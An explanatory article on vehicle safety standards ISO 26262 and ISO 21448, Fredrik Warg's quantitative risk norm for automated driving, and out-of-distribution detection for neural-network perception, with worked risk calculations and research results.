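# Fredrik Warg on ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and the residual risk from performance limitations in automated driving

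## How a vehicle can be unsafe with nothing broken: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and Warg's work

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers harm that a car can cause when no part has failed but its sensors, software or specification are not good enough for the conditions. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Developers of an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task for an extended period, need both standards, especially when no human supervises the system. Fredrik Warg, a senior researcher at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, has worked for about a decade, nearly always with co-authors, on how developers could show that such a system is safe enough.

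### A pedestrian in low sun

An automated car might be driving into a low winter sun when a woman steps onto a crossing. Nothing in the car is broken. The camera delivers its images on time, and the software that detects people runs without error. But glare has washed out the part of the image where she is, so the software doesn't detect her and the car doesn't slow down.

The current edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) divides an event like this into a sequence of steps. The low sun is the triggering condition, the specific condition of the driving scenario that starts the sequence. It activates a functional insufficiency, which here means that the camera and its software cannot cope with so much contrast. The first effect is a wrong output from that element of the car, an empty list of pedestrians. If nothing else on board makes up for the error, the vehicle as a whole shows hazardous behaviour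 and drives on at speed towards the crossing. This behaviour leads to harm only if someone is in the way and nobody gets the situation under control in time.

Engineers can break the chain at any link. For example, if they add a radar that detects pedestrians in any light, the camera's weakness remains but leads to hazardous behaviour only when the radar falls short at the same moment. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency. Excessive caution can also be hazardous. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

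NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has investigated crashes similar to the low-sun case. They involved Tesla's driver assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. The regulator's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine incidents in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the software that detects degraded vision might have affected three of the nine. Human drivers had already crashed in the same glare before the fatal crash, which happened in Arizona in 2023. The victim had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around the crashed cars, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal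 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

The parallel is limited because a human is supposed to supervise this system and NHTSA has not established that every component was working properly. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is still an inquiry into a possible defect.

### When something does break

If water got into a connector in the car from the low-sun example, the camera image could freeze and the software would keep searching a picture several seconds old. The result would be the same for the woman on the crossing, but a different standard would apply because a part had stopped working as designed. This is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) makes the same distinction. It counts a fault or error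 only if the system deviates from its intended behaviour as a result, and treats whether the intended behaviour is itself safe as a separate matter.

ISO 26262 thus assumes that the intended functionality is safe. This is reasonable for an electronic brake controller, since engineers have long known what a brake should do. But for a system that has to detect a person against the sun, much of the risk comes from cases where the assumption is false. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, a mistake that the designers built in, but it treats the two separately because their remedies differ.

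The working core of ISO 26262 is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the ways in which a function could malfunction, combine each with the driving situations in which that could happen, and rate every combination on three scales:

- severity, from S0 to S3, for how badly people could be hurt
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in that situation
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver or other people involved to avert the harm

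Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The worst rating on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one, through C, B and A to QM, where ordinary quality management is enough. A frozen camera image in town traffic could kill someone, town driving is an everyday situation, and without a driver nobody is likely to step in, so the result is ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability might improve by one step and the level would be C.

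For each hazard that needs an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle, such as "a loss of camera data must not lead to a collision with a pedestrian". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, which determines how rigorously they must design, test and review everything used to meet the goal. Under ASIL D, for example, random hardware failures should violate the goal less than once in a hundred million hours of operation.

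A team can develop pedestrian detection to ASIL D, with every review done and every chip monitored, and the system may still miss pedestrians at sunset because none of this work makes the camera see better. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project, describes a second difficulty. An ADS makes its own decisions about how to reduce risk, for example by slowing down, and so it changes the exposure and hazards that the analysis is supposed to rate. There may also be too many situations for anyone to argue that the list is complete. The project's answer was the quantitative risk norm, a set of maximum frequencies for consequences of different severity.

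### Specification and performance

The scope of ISO 21448 covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. One is a gap in the specification. In ISO's examples, a car cannot process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, and an adaptive cruise control lets the car follow too closely because its headway rule is incomplete. The other is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's range, a processor's speed or an actuator's force. ISO's draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), called this a "performance limitation". The final text calls it a "performance insufficiency", but the older term is still used, for example in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025).

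The low-sun case could be a performance insufficiency or a gap in the specification. If the specification requires the car to detect pedestrians at 50 metres in any daylight and the camera cannot, the performance is insufficient. If nobody thought of low sun and the supplier delivered exactly the camera specified, the gap is in the specification. The difference matters in practice because fitting a better camera leaves the requirement missing, so the next supplier will miss it too.

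Machine learning makes faults harder to tell apart from performance limitations. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on examples and never fully specify what it should recognise. According to Patel and colleagues, such systems are prone to reacting unpredictably to events unlike their training data and to treating similar inputs differently. ISO names machine learning in the introduction to ISO 21448, and a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, now covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

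ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the car then ignores a stop sign. The driver's misuse is a triggering condition, much as the sun can be. The standard does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas, which Patel and colleagues number as follows.

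| Area | Known to the developer? | Hazardous? | Example for the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Pedestrian at noon under an overcast sky |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian in low sun, after tests have revealed the problem |
| 3 | No | Yes | Pedestrian in low sun, before anyone has thought of it |
| 4 | No | No | An odd scene that nobody foresaw and that the car handles well |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. For area 2 it is fairly clear how to do this, because the engineers know the triggering condition. They can reproduce it on a test track or in simulation and change the design until the car can handle it. They can also restrict the function, for example by excluding driving towards a low sun from its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the manufacturer has designed the system to operate. When the sun sinks too far, the car would go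 to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. This works only if the car can detect that the light has become too difficult, and failure to do so was one of the things that went wrong in the Tesla crashes.

Area 3 is harder because developers cannot write tests for scenarios they have not thought of. They search for these scenarios through long test drives, simulations and systematic analysis, and every one they find moves to area 2. The search continues after the vehicle is sold, and the 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase that includes monitoring vehicles in the field. Developers can only estimate the size of area 3, so any claim about the safety of an ADS depends heavily on the argument behind that estimate.

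### How much risk may remain

Some risk will remain in both hazardous areas. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the ISO 26262 definition of residual risk, "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", and treats evaluating that risk as a key activity under ISO 21448. The standard allows some residual risk as long as it is not unreasonable, meaning that people do not judge it unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot test a car directly against that definition, so ISO 21448 uses two intermediate concepts that are more concrete.

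The acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of risk. It can be a number, such as one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. It can also be a comparison. For example, an unwanted steering correction might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. The validation target is the result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. ISO's definitions use the letters X and Y rather than specific numbers, so the developer has to choose the values and defend them.

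Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one hazardous behaviour of a certain kind per million kilometres. If such events occur at random with a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without seeing any is e^(−*rn*). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit needs this probability to be at most 0.05 when *r* equals the limit, so *n* must be about 3/*r*, or three million kilometres without an event. If the plan allows for one event, the distance grows to about 4.7 million kilometres. If the limit is one fatal accident per hundred million kilometres, the vehicle would have to drive three hundred million kilometres without one, so few people expect test drives alone to show that the limit is met.

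The result also holds only if the test kilometres resemble those customers will drive. Three million kilometres at midday in June would provide almost no evidence about the case of the woman on the crossing. If the developer changes the software halfway through, the kilometres before the change were, strictly speaking, driven by a different system.

In practice, developers also rely on precedent. The 2025 paper quotes a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems. Level 3 systems drive themselves but need a user ready to take over. According to the draft, the appropriate amount of real-world test driving for them is about the same as for the best current driver assistance systems. That may be sensible, but it sets a test distance without deriving it from any level of risk.

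The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still valid, according to the Swedish standards institute (SIS) in its catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO is preparing a second edition under the same title and opened the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so a replacement is probably some years off.

### Warg's part

Warg holds a doctorate in computer engineering from Chalmers University of Technology. His RISE staff page, *Fredrik Warg*, describes him as research lead in the Dependable Transport Systems unit, where he also carries out functional safety assessments. An older version of the page lists him as taking part in standards work on ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 and OpenODD, an effort to standardise how engineers describe an ODD.

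Three Swedish projects follow on from one another. Rolf Johansson managed the first, FUSE, from 2013 to 2016, according to *FUSE*, a page from the Swedish traffic safety centre SAFER. Warg managed the other two, ESPLANADE from 2017 to 2020 and SALIENCE4CAV from 2021 to 2023. SAFER's *SALIENCE4CAV* describes the last project as a continuation of the other two. The European projects ROADVIEW, on automated driving in harsh weather, and SUNRISE, on a shared framework for safety assessment, came later. RISE credits Warg with leading two national projects but no European ones, and his work on ROADVIEW and SUNRISE appears in joint papers and reports.

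The record consists of technical papers and project reports, with almost no opinion pieces. Warg lists sixteen published papers from ESPLANADE. He co-wrote seven of them, four as first author. The partners included Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo's subsidiary Volvo Technology and the supplier Veoneer, so some of the co-authors work for companies that would have to apply the methods. It is less clear how well the methods work in a real development project, because the main advances came late in ESPLANADE and the partners spent less effort than planned on evaluating them with prototype tools.

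## 2016 to 2020: one risk budget for faults and performance limitations

Under ISO 26262, engineers start a hazard analysis from an item definition, which describes the function to be analysed. The driver is responsible for everything outside that description, so without a driver, nobody covers it. In *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement*, Warg, Gassilewski and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed deriving the item definition from the hazard analysis instead. They wanted to prevent dangerous failures caused by too narrow a specification, a problem that ISO 21448 would later cover.

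Their method uses two generic trees, one of driving situations and one of hazards, the ways the vehicle could become dangerous. Each pairing of a situation with a hazard is a hazardous event. The list of events soon becomes long, so engineers classify them to find the few that place the toughest demands on the design. If those demands are too hard to meet, they narrow the function, for example by lowering its top speed, and go through the trees again until the list stops changing.

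By 2020, Warg and one of his co-authors, Rolf Johansson, had given up on this approach. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), Warg, Johansson and colleagues concluded that the 2016 method did not effectively solve the problem of completeness. A situation tree with ten properties and five alternatives for each contains nearly ten million combinations, and a stable list shows only that the engineers find nothing new in the trees they drew. Hazards for tactical decisions, such as how fast to approach a crossing, had also proved difficult to define.

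### Why the standard hazard analysis fits an ADS badly

Warg and colleagues had four objections to using the HARA of ISO 26262 for an ADS. One was that the number of relevant situations is practically infinite unless the ODD is very small, a problem they had already encountered.

Exposure was also difficult to estimate for an ADS. For a car with a driver, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people use their cars. An ADS influences its own exposure, so exposure depends on a design that does not exist yet. If engineers assume that a situation is rare and then build a system that makes it common, the analysis is wrong.

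They also doubted that engineers could define a hazard for an ADS separately from the situation. Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, roughly half of what a car normally achieves. In an ordinary car the fault is a hazard, because a driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian expects more. But an ADS with information about the fault can slow down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the faulty car can stop from 35 km/h in about the distance that a car with working brakes needs from 50. The danger therefore depends on what information the ADS has and how it drives.

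Their last objection was that a HARA gives snow, or pedestrians running across the street, one average exposure rating for all places and seasons. This can make the design too cautious in summer. An ADS could instead adjust its driving using current data about where it is.

### A budget for each kind of harm

In the QRN, the developer first divides harm into consequence classes, such as light injury, moderate injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency per hour of operation for each. Less serious events, such as frightening a pedestrian or forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre, can have their own classes, normally with higher maximum frequencies than injuries.

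Next, the developer sorts all possible traffic incidents into types. Most types are defined by a kind of road user or object and a range of impact speeds, but near misses are defined by distance and relative speed. The types must be mutually exclusive and, for completeness, together cover every conceivable incident. Nobody can list every situation in which a car might hit a pedestrian, but every such collision has an impact speed, so a few speed ranges can cover them all.

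The incident types also have to be useful to the engineers. Warg and colleagues see no point in a separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia, because the perception system cannot recognise them. Some incidents are hard to assign to a type, such as a crash that the ADS provokes between two other cars. For pile-ups, the authors assume for now that developers can add up the collisions pair by pair.

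One type of incident can have several consequences, so the developer estimates from accident data what share of each type leads to each class of harm. For every consequence class, the contributions of all *n* incident types must stay below the limit:

*p*₁*F*₁ + *p*₂*F*₂ + … + *pₙFₙ* < *L*

Here *F* is the frequency of an incident type, *p* is the share of those incidents that ends in this class of harm, and *L* is the limit for the class. Each incident type then becomes one safety goal, for example that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds under 10 km/h must stay below a certain frequency.

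The following example is invented. The limit for moderate injury is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 30% of low-speed pedestrian collisions cause such an injury. All figures in the table are in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| | Low-speed pedestrian collisions | Moderate injuries from them | Moderate injuries from other incidents | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Revised design | 6 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |

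The first design exceeds the limit, so the developer has to make these collisions rarer or reduce another part of the total. At 6 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the total is slightly below the limit. If the other 70% of the collisions cause light injuries, those injuries also become rarer.

The engineers can then split the 6 × 10⁻⁷ by cause. They might allow 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for hardware faults, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for design faults and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for performance limitations, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun. Because all three allowances are in the same unit, the engineers can see that even perfect hardware would remove only a twelfth of the collisions.

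Adding up frequencies also avoids a weakness of the ASIL scheme. Thousands of software elements can inherit ASIL A from a single safety goal, and the goal is still rated ASIL A however many there are. In a numerical budget, each additional element that could cause the collision uses up part of the allowed frequency.

The figure for design faults is the hardest to defend. Hardware suppliers have failure statistics, and engineers can count how often a detector misses a pedestrian, but a code review does not produce a rate of mistakes per hour. For design faults, Warg and colleagues would keep using the qualitative evidence that ISO 26262 requires. When Warg wrote the final report on ESPLANADE, how to combine that evidence with the numbers still needed research.

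### One hazard analysis instead of two

If one budget covers every cause, a developer may not need separate hazard analyses for faults and for functional insufficiencies. Warg and colleagues proposed the QRN as a replacement for both the HARA in ISO 26262 and the one in ISO/PAS 21448, then the preliminary version of the SOTIF standard.

Their argument starts from automatic emergency braking, which can cause harm while doing exactly what its specification requires. If a pedestrian is in front of the car and a heavy truck is close behind, no obvious rule avoids both collisions. The developer has promised the user a particular reaction, and that reaction may be wrong. An ADS makes no such promise and controls the whole journey, so its specification can be to "drive safely from A to B", which they consider safe by definition. Any harm is then a deviation from the specification, and a single analysis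 can cover it.

An ADS will sometimes be between a pedestrian and a truck as well, but it could have slowed down earlier, and both kinds of collision count against the budget. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a similar case, with a jaywalking pedestrian ahead and a vehicle behind, to show how limits on several levels of injury could guide the driving. Magnus Gyllenhammar co-wrote the QRN paper, but Warg was not involved in the 2026 paper.

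The weak point is that "drive safely from A to B" is too general to build a car from. Engineers have to turn it into detailed requirements, and every step can introduce a gap in the specification. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives the example of potholes. Unless the item definition requires the vehicle to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, an analysis under ISO 26262 will not produce any requirement about them. Under the QRN, a collision caused by a pothole would count against the budget, but engineers would still have to think of potholes for the car to be designed to slow down for them.

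Warg and colleagues would probably accept this, since they still analyse scenarios, but in the functional safety concept, the design step in which engineers decide how the system will meet its safety goals. The developer does not need a second set of top-level goals, but the search for triggering conditions is as large as before. A collision with the woman on the crossing belongs to an incident type whether or not anyone has thought of low sun, but if nobody has, the developer will underestimate how often such collisions happen. The method therefore guarantees a complete list of outcomes, but not that the engineers know the causes.

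BMW's approach suggests that developers can merge the two analyses without claiming that an ADS is safe by definition. Werling and colleagues found that large parts of the work on faults and on performance limitations were identical, and that keeping two frameworks consistent took extra effort. They handle both in one framework but treat insufficient specification as a further source of risk. This seems safer because it leaves the specification open to question.

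According to the position paper *The Importance of Active Choices in Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, very general hazardous events make completeness easier to show but may impose strict requirements on too much of the design. The QRN's goals are very general. The QRN addresses this problem by letting engineers set a modest target for each part when several parts back each other up.

### Two sensors in fog

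A requirement not to overlook pedestrians may be far too strict for any single sensor to meet. Warg and colleagues point out that several redundant sensors could meet it together, even if each sensor's target is so modest that ISO 26262 would rate it QM. This works only if the engineers combine the figures for the individual sensors correctly.

Suppose that a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and one in 10 in fog, and that 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses about two pedestrians in 1,000 on average. Multiplying these averages suggests that both sensors miss the pedestrian in about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters.

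But the fog affects both sensors at once. Even if their misses are independent in any given weather, the correct calculation is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.1², or about 1 × 10⁻⁴. The simple multiplication gives a result 25 times too low, and about 99% of the double misses happen in fog. If the developer excluded fog from the ODD, the figure would fall to one in a million, provided the car could reliably detect fog.

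ESPLANADE studied this problem, which it called incomplete redundancy. Traditional functional safety assumes complete redundancy, in which either of two channels can do the whole job. Warg reports that the project tried probabilistic requirements, analyses of sensor limitations, and safety contracts, which specify what a component guarantees under certain assumptions. In the fog example, each sensor might have one guarantee for clear air and a weaker one for fog, and the car would need to know which one applied. Anders Cassel and other project members, without Warg, worked out how to write such contracts for a set of sensors. The project did not find a complete solution, and it listed a solid mathematical description of incomplete redundancy as future research.

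Getting this right would greatly reduce the testing needed. In a simplified example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues calculate from these counts that the whole system will fail in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

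The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. The authors justify this for a first analysis by noting that camera, lidar and radar use different technologies. Their full framework has a separate step for dependent performance, and the fog example shows why it is needed. Only about ten of 1,000 encounters would be in fog. Each sensor would miss about two pedestrians in total, much as in the BMW example, and the chance of seeing a double miss would be about 10%. The data would look reassuring although the true rate of double misses was 25 times the rate calculated from the averages.

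### Rates too low to observe

A developer needs about 5 million hours of driving without a low-speed pedestrian collision to show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would need 500 days to cover those hours, and they would all have to run the same software throughout. ESPLANADE did not settle how developers should verify safety goals of this kind.

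Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make the same point about comparisons with human drivers. Nobody can accurately measure the rate of fatal accidents early in deployment. Minor crashes are more common and give an earlier indication, but it is uncertain how well they predict deaths. This also limits how much the near misses in the QRN can help developers. The usual calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. If every car runs the same software, a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of them at once, after millions of uneventful hours.

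Waymo, which operates driverless robotaxis in the United States, reviews each release against twelve criteria rather than relying on one total. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) write that risks from such diverse sources cannot currently be added up in a fully quantitative way. One criterion resembles the QRN because it compares predicted collision rates, separated by severity, with a human benchmark. Others concern compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and cars that stop where they obstruct traffic.

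This avoids false precision about things nobody can measure well, such as the rate of design faults, but it leaves more to the judgement of the people who approve the release. The paper contains no numerical targets, so a reader cannot tell how much residual risk Waymo accepts.

### Who bears the risk, and who sets the limit

A developer could meet every limit in the QRN and still produce a result that most people would reject. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the rest happen because automated cars roll through stop signs.

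Warg and colleagues saw part of this problem, writing that it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children because children proved harder to avoid. However, their inequality allows this, since the sum is the same whoever the victims are. To prevent it, the developer would have to add a separate incident type for children with its own limit.

Such a limit requires more evidence. If the share for children were a tenth of the 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the earlier example, the developer would need 50 million hours without a collision instead of 5 million. A safety goal is also hard to write for a group that the car cannot recognise. Koopman and Widen mention people with sensory impairments among those who might bear more of the risk. For them, the developer may only be able to check accident records afterwards. Waymo's criteria include a separate review of how its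 cars behave near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which at least prevents good results for car occupants from hiding a problem with these road users.

The QRN does not specify how high the limits should be. Warg and colleagues considered this partly a political question, and the final report on ESPLANADE still listed it as open. RISE lists *Choosing Risk Acceptance Criteria for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) among Warg's later publications.

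Regulators have so far used human driving as the reference. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), this is true of both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, and it remains unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The EU rules tie the criterion to the system's ODD, while the UN regulation does not. Tying it to the ODD can change the limit considerably. In Pennsylvania, Koopman and Widen note, the rate of deaths per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the turnpike. A developer who used the average for all roads as the limit for a motorway-only system could therefore meet it with a car more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

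## 2021 to 2023: machine-learning perception and unfamiliar inputs

A risk budget needs a figure for how often the car will overlook a pedestrian, and an ADS typically detects pedestrians with a trained neural network. SALIENCE4CAV, a project Warg managed, devoted a work package to the safety of such networks. Its wider aim was to let manufacturers update vehicle software regularly, which is difficult because, as RISE explains, the safety argument has to be complete and consistent for every update. The partners included Zenseact, Veoneer, the technical university KTH and Epiroc, which brought in mining vehicles. The project led to fifteen publications, according to its summary for Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund it. Project members developed their methods mainly in theory, with simulations in some cases.

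### Why a trained network is a hard case

Because engineers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, they train a neural network by adjusting its weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a set of images. Henriksson's doctoral thesis at Chalmers, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), reports that at ASIL D, about two thirds of the 75 risk-reduction techniques in the software part of ISO 26262 either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. In fault injection, for example, engineers deliberately corrupt a value in a program to test whether it handles the error, but corrupting one weight among millions reveals almost nothing.

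ISO 21448 suits a neural network better, because a network can fail without any component being faulty. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard, 56 of them for verification and evaluating residual risk, but finds little guidance on how to judge whether a safety measure for a neural network works.

A network can also be wrong with high confidence. In Scandinavia, some people travel in winter by kicksled, a chair on long steel runners that the rider pushes from behind. A network trained on German streets in summer has no class for kicksleds, so it assigns the sled a class from its fixed list. That class may be "bicycle" or even "road", and its score can still be high because the score compares the classes with each other and does not measure whether any of them fits.

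Accuracy figures do not reveal this problem. If a network misses people in 1% of images and the misses are scattered, a car that takes ten images a second will probably detect a missed person a tenth of a second later. If all the misses are people on kicksleds, the car never detects them, although the accuracy is the same. Henriksson suggests a requirement closer to actual driving: in 99% of ten-image sequences, no more than two images may fall below a set quality. Henriksson could not test this in the thesis because the labelled images in the dataset were too far apart in time.

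### One kicksled, three uses

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023) wanted to connect machine-learning metrics with safety requirements on the whole vehicle. Warg is the fourth of the eight authors. They chose out-of-distribution (OoD) detection, which recognises inputs that differ from the model's training data. A detector typically scores how unusual each input is, and inputs above a threshold count as unfamiliar. They proposed using such a detector before release, when choosing the ODD and while the car is driving.

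Before release, developers would count how often the test cars meet something unfamiliar. One unfamiliar object, such as a kicksled, would be little reason to stop a release. But if the cars kept meeting new things every few minutes, the training data would not yet cover the ODD and the software would not be ready. The count gives developers some evidence about area 3 of ISO 21448, the unknown hazardous scenarios. A low count could also mean that the detector misses unfamiliar inputs, so developers need to test it on inputs they know to be unfamiliar.

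Detecting unfamiliar inputs such as the kicksled also helps the developer decide where the car may drive. If most of them come from snowy streets, the developer can exclude snow from the ODD for the first release. Henriksson suggests running the software in shadow mode, in which it processes the camera images without controlling the car. The developer collects the kicksled images that the software flags, labels them, retrains the network and tests it again before adding snow to the ODD. Some detectors then need retuning, because their settings apply to only one version of the network, and a project that aimed at frequent updates would have to repeat this work regularly.

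After release, a kicksled might still appear on a cleared street. Warg and his co-authors propose that the car consider going to a minimal risk condition if the detector flags a sequence of images as unfamiliar.

The authors argue here for a method they developed in workshops between companies, but they do not measure how much risk it removes.

### What happened on unfamiliar roads

The closest thing to a measurement is a separate experiment that received funding from SALIENCE4CAV but did not involve Warg. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2023), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested three networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images, mostly from German cities. The networks assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. The test images came from three other driving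 datasets and from Cityscapes images not used in training.

For each pixel, a network outputs 19 numbers, one per class. The team collected these outputs for up to a million correctly classified training pixels per class and calculated their mean *μ* and covariance *S*, which describes how they vary together. The unfamiliarity score of a new pixel with output *o* is its Mahalanobis distance from the class that the network has chosen:

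*d* = √((*o* − *μ*) *S*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*)ᵀ)

With one value instead of 19, this would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The team then rejected every pixel whose distance exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, the share of labelled pixels that the network still classifies. It should also reduce risk, which here means the share of misclassified pixels, calculated as 1 − TP/(TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number in the class that the network missed.

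The team set two hypothetical requirements, a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%, to show how a safety engineer might use the trade-off. The table gives the percentage coverage remaining at 15% risk.

| Images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe (validation set) | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
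| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the American images, the networks could reach the target only by rejecting nearly every pixel. The best network could keep half of the BDD100K pixels only with a permitted risk of 28.6%. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk increased as the team rejected more pixels, because the filter removed correct predictions and kept wrong ones. PSPNet had been the best of the three on Cityscapes, so a developer who chose a network by its score on familiar roads would have chosen the wrong one for the other datasets.

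Some of the collapse has little to do with unfamiliar streets, because the datasets also differ in cameras and labelling rules, and some BDD100K cameras do not face forward. Two of the three networks met both requirements on KITTI-360, which follows the Cityscapes labelling style. However, the team tried sixty thresholds for each image, which would be infeasible in a moving car, so the table shows close to the best that the method could do. The experiment scored only the 19 shared classes, so it did not test whether the distance would reveal an object outside them, such as a kicksled.

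Rejecting pixels has limits even on familiar images. On the Cityscapes training set, Henriksson could reduce PSPNet's risk to 5% only by rejecting 38% of the pixels, and no threshold reduced it to 2%. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and say that the car should then proceed with caution.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

The network might label the kicksled "road" and produce the same 19 numbers it normally produces for road. The Mahalanobis distance would then be small and the detector would not flag the kicksled, because this version of the score uses only the network's output. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a more general version of the problem. An unfamiliar object can share its texture or shape with a familiar one,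 so the model's learned features hardly differ between the two even when their meanings differ greatly. A network can also misread ordinary inputs inside its ODD because of flaws in its training.

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Hodge and colleagues retell the example of a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes its network uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. For a car, the equivalent might be a strange advertisement on a house wall. They would like detectors to ignore anything irrelevant to the task. They also criticise researchers who equate "out of distribution" with unsafe, and who use a detector's accuracy to judge how safely it will operate.

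At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for a sequence of flagged images, as Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues propose, filters out isolated errors. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so an advertisement that triggers one false alarm may trigger ten in a row. Waiting for ten images also takes about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

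Each unnecessary stop carries a risk, for example that the driver behind reacts too late. Suppose that one stop in 100,000 causes a moderate injury. A car that stops once in a hundred hours then adds 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, a quarter of the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ in the earlier budget example. If it stops every hour, it adds 25 times the limit. A minimal risk condition therefore works as a response to poor perception only if the alarms are rare or the car can stop somewhere safe. SALIENCE4CAV also worked on principles for safe minimal risk manoeuvres for single and cooperating vehicles.

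Detectors have improved since 2023, but difficult cases remain. Hodge and colleagues report that a model trained on both images and text recognised unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but someone must anticipate an object, such as a kicksled, to supply its name. The reviewers still count such close resemblances among the open problems. They add that researchers test most methods on small or medium-sized datasets, and that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also finds that earlier driving studies covered a narrow range of detectors and conditions. For now, the absence of a warning from a detector is weak evidence that the network has interpreted the scene correctly.

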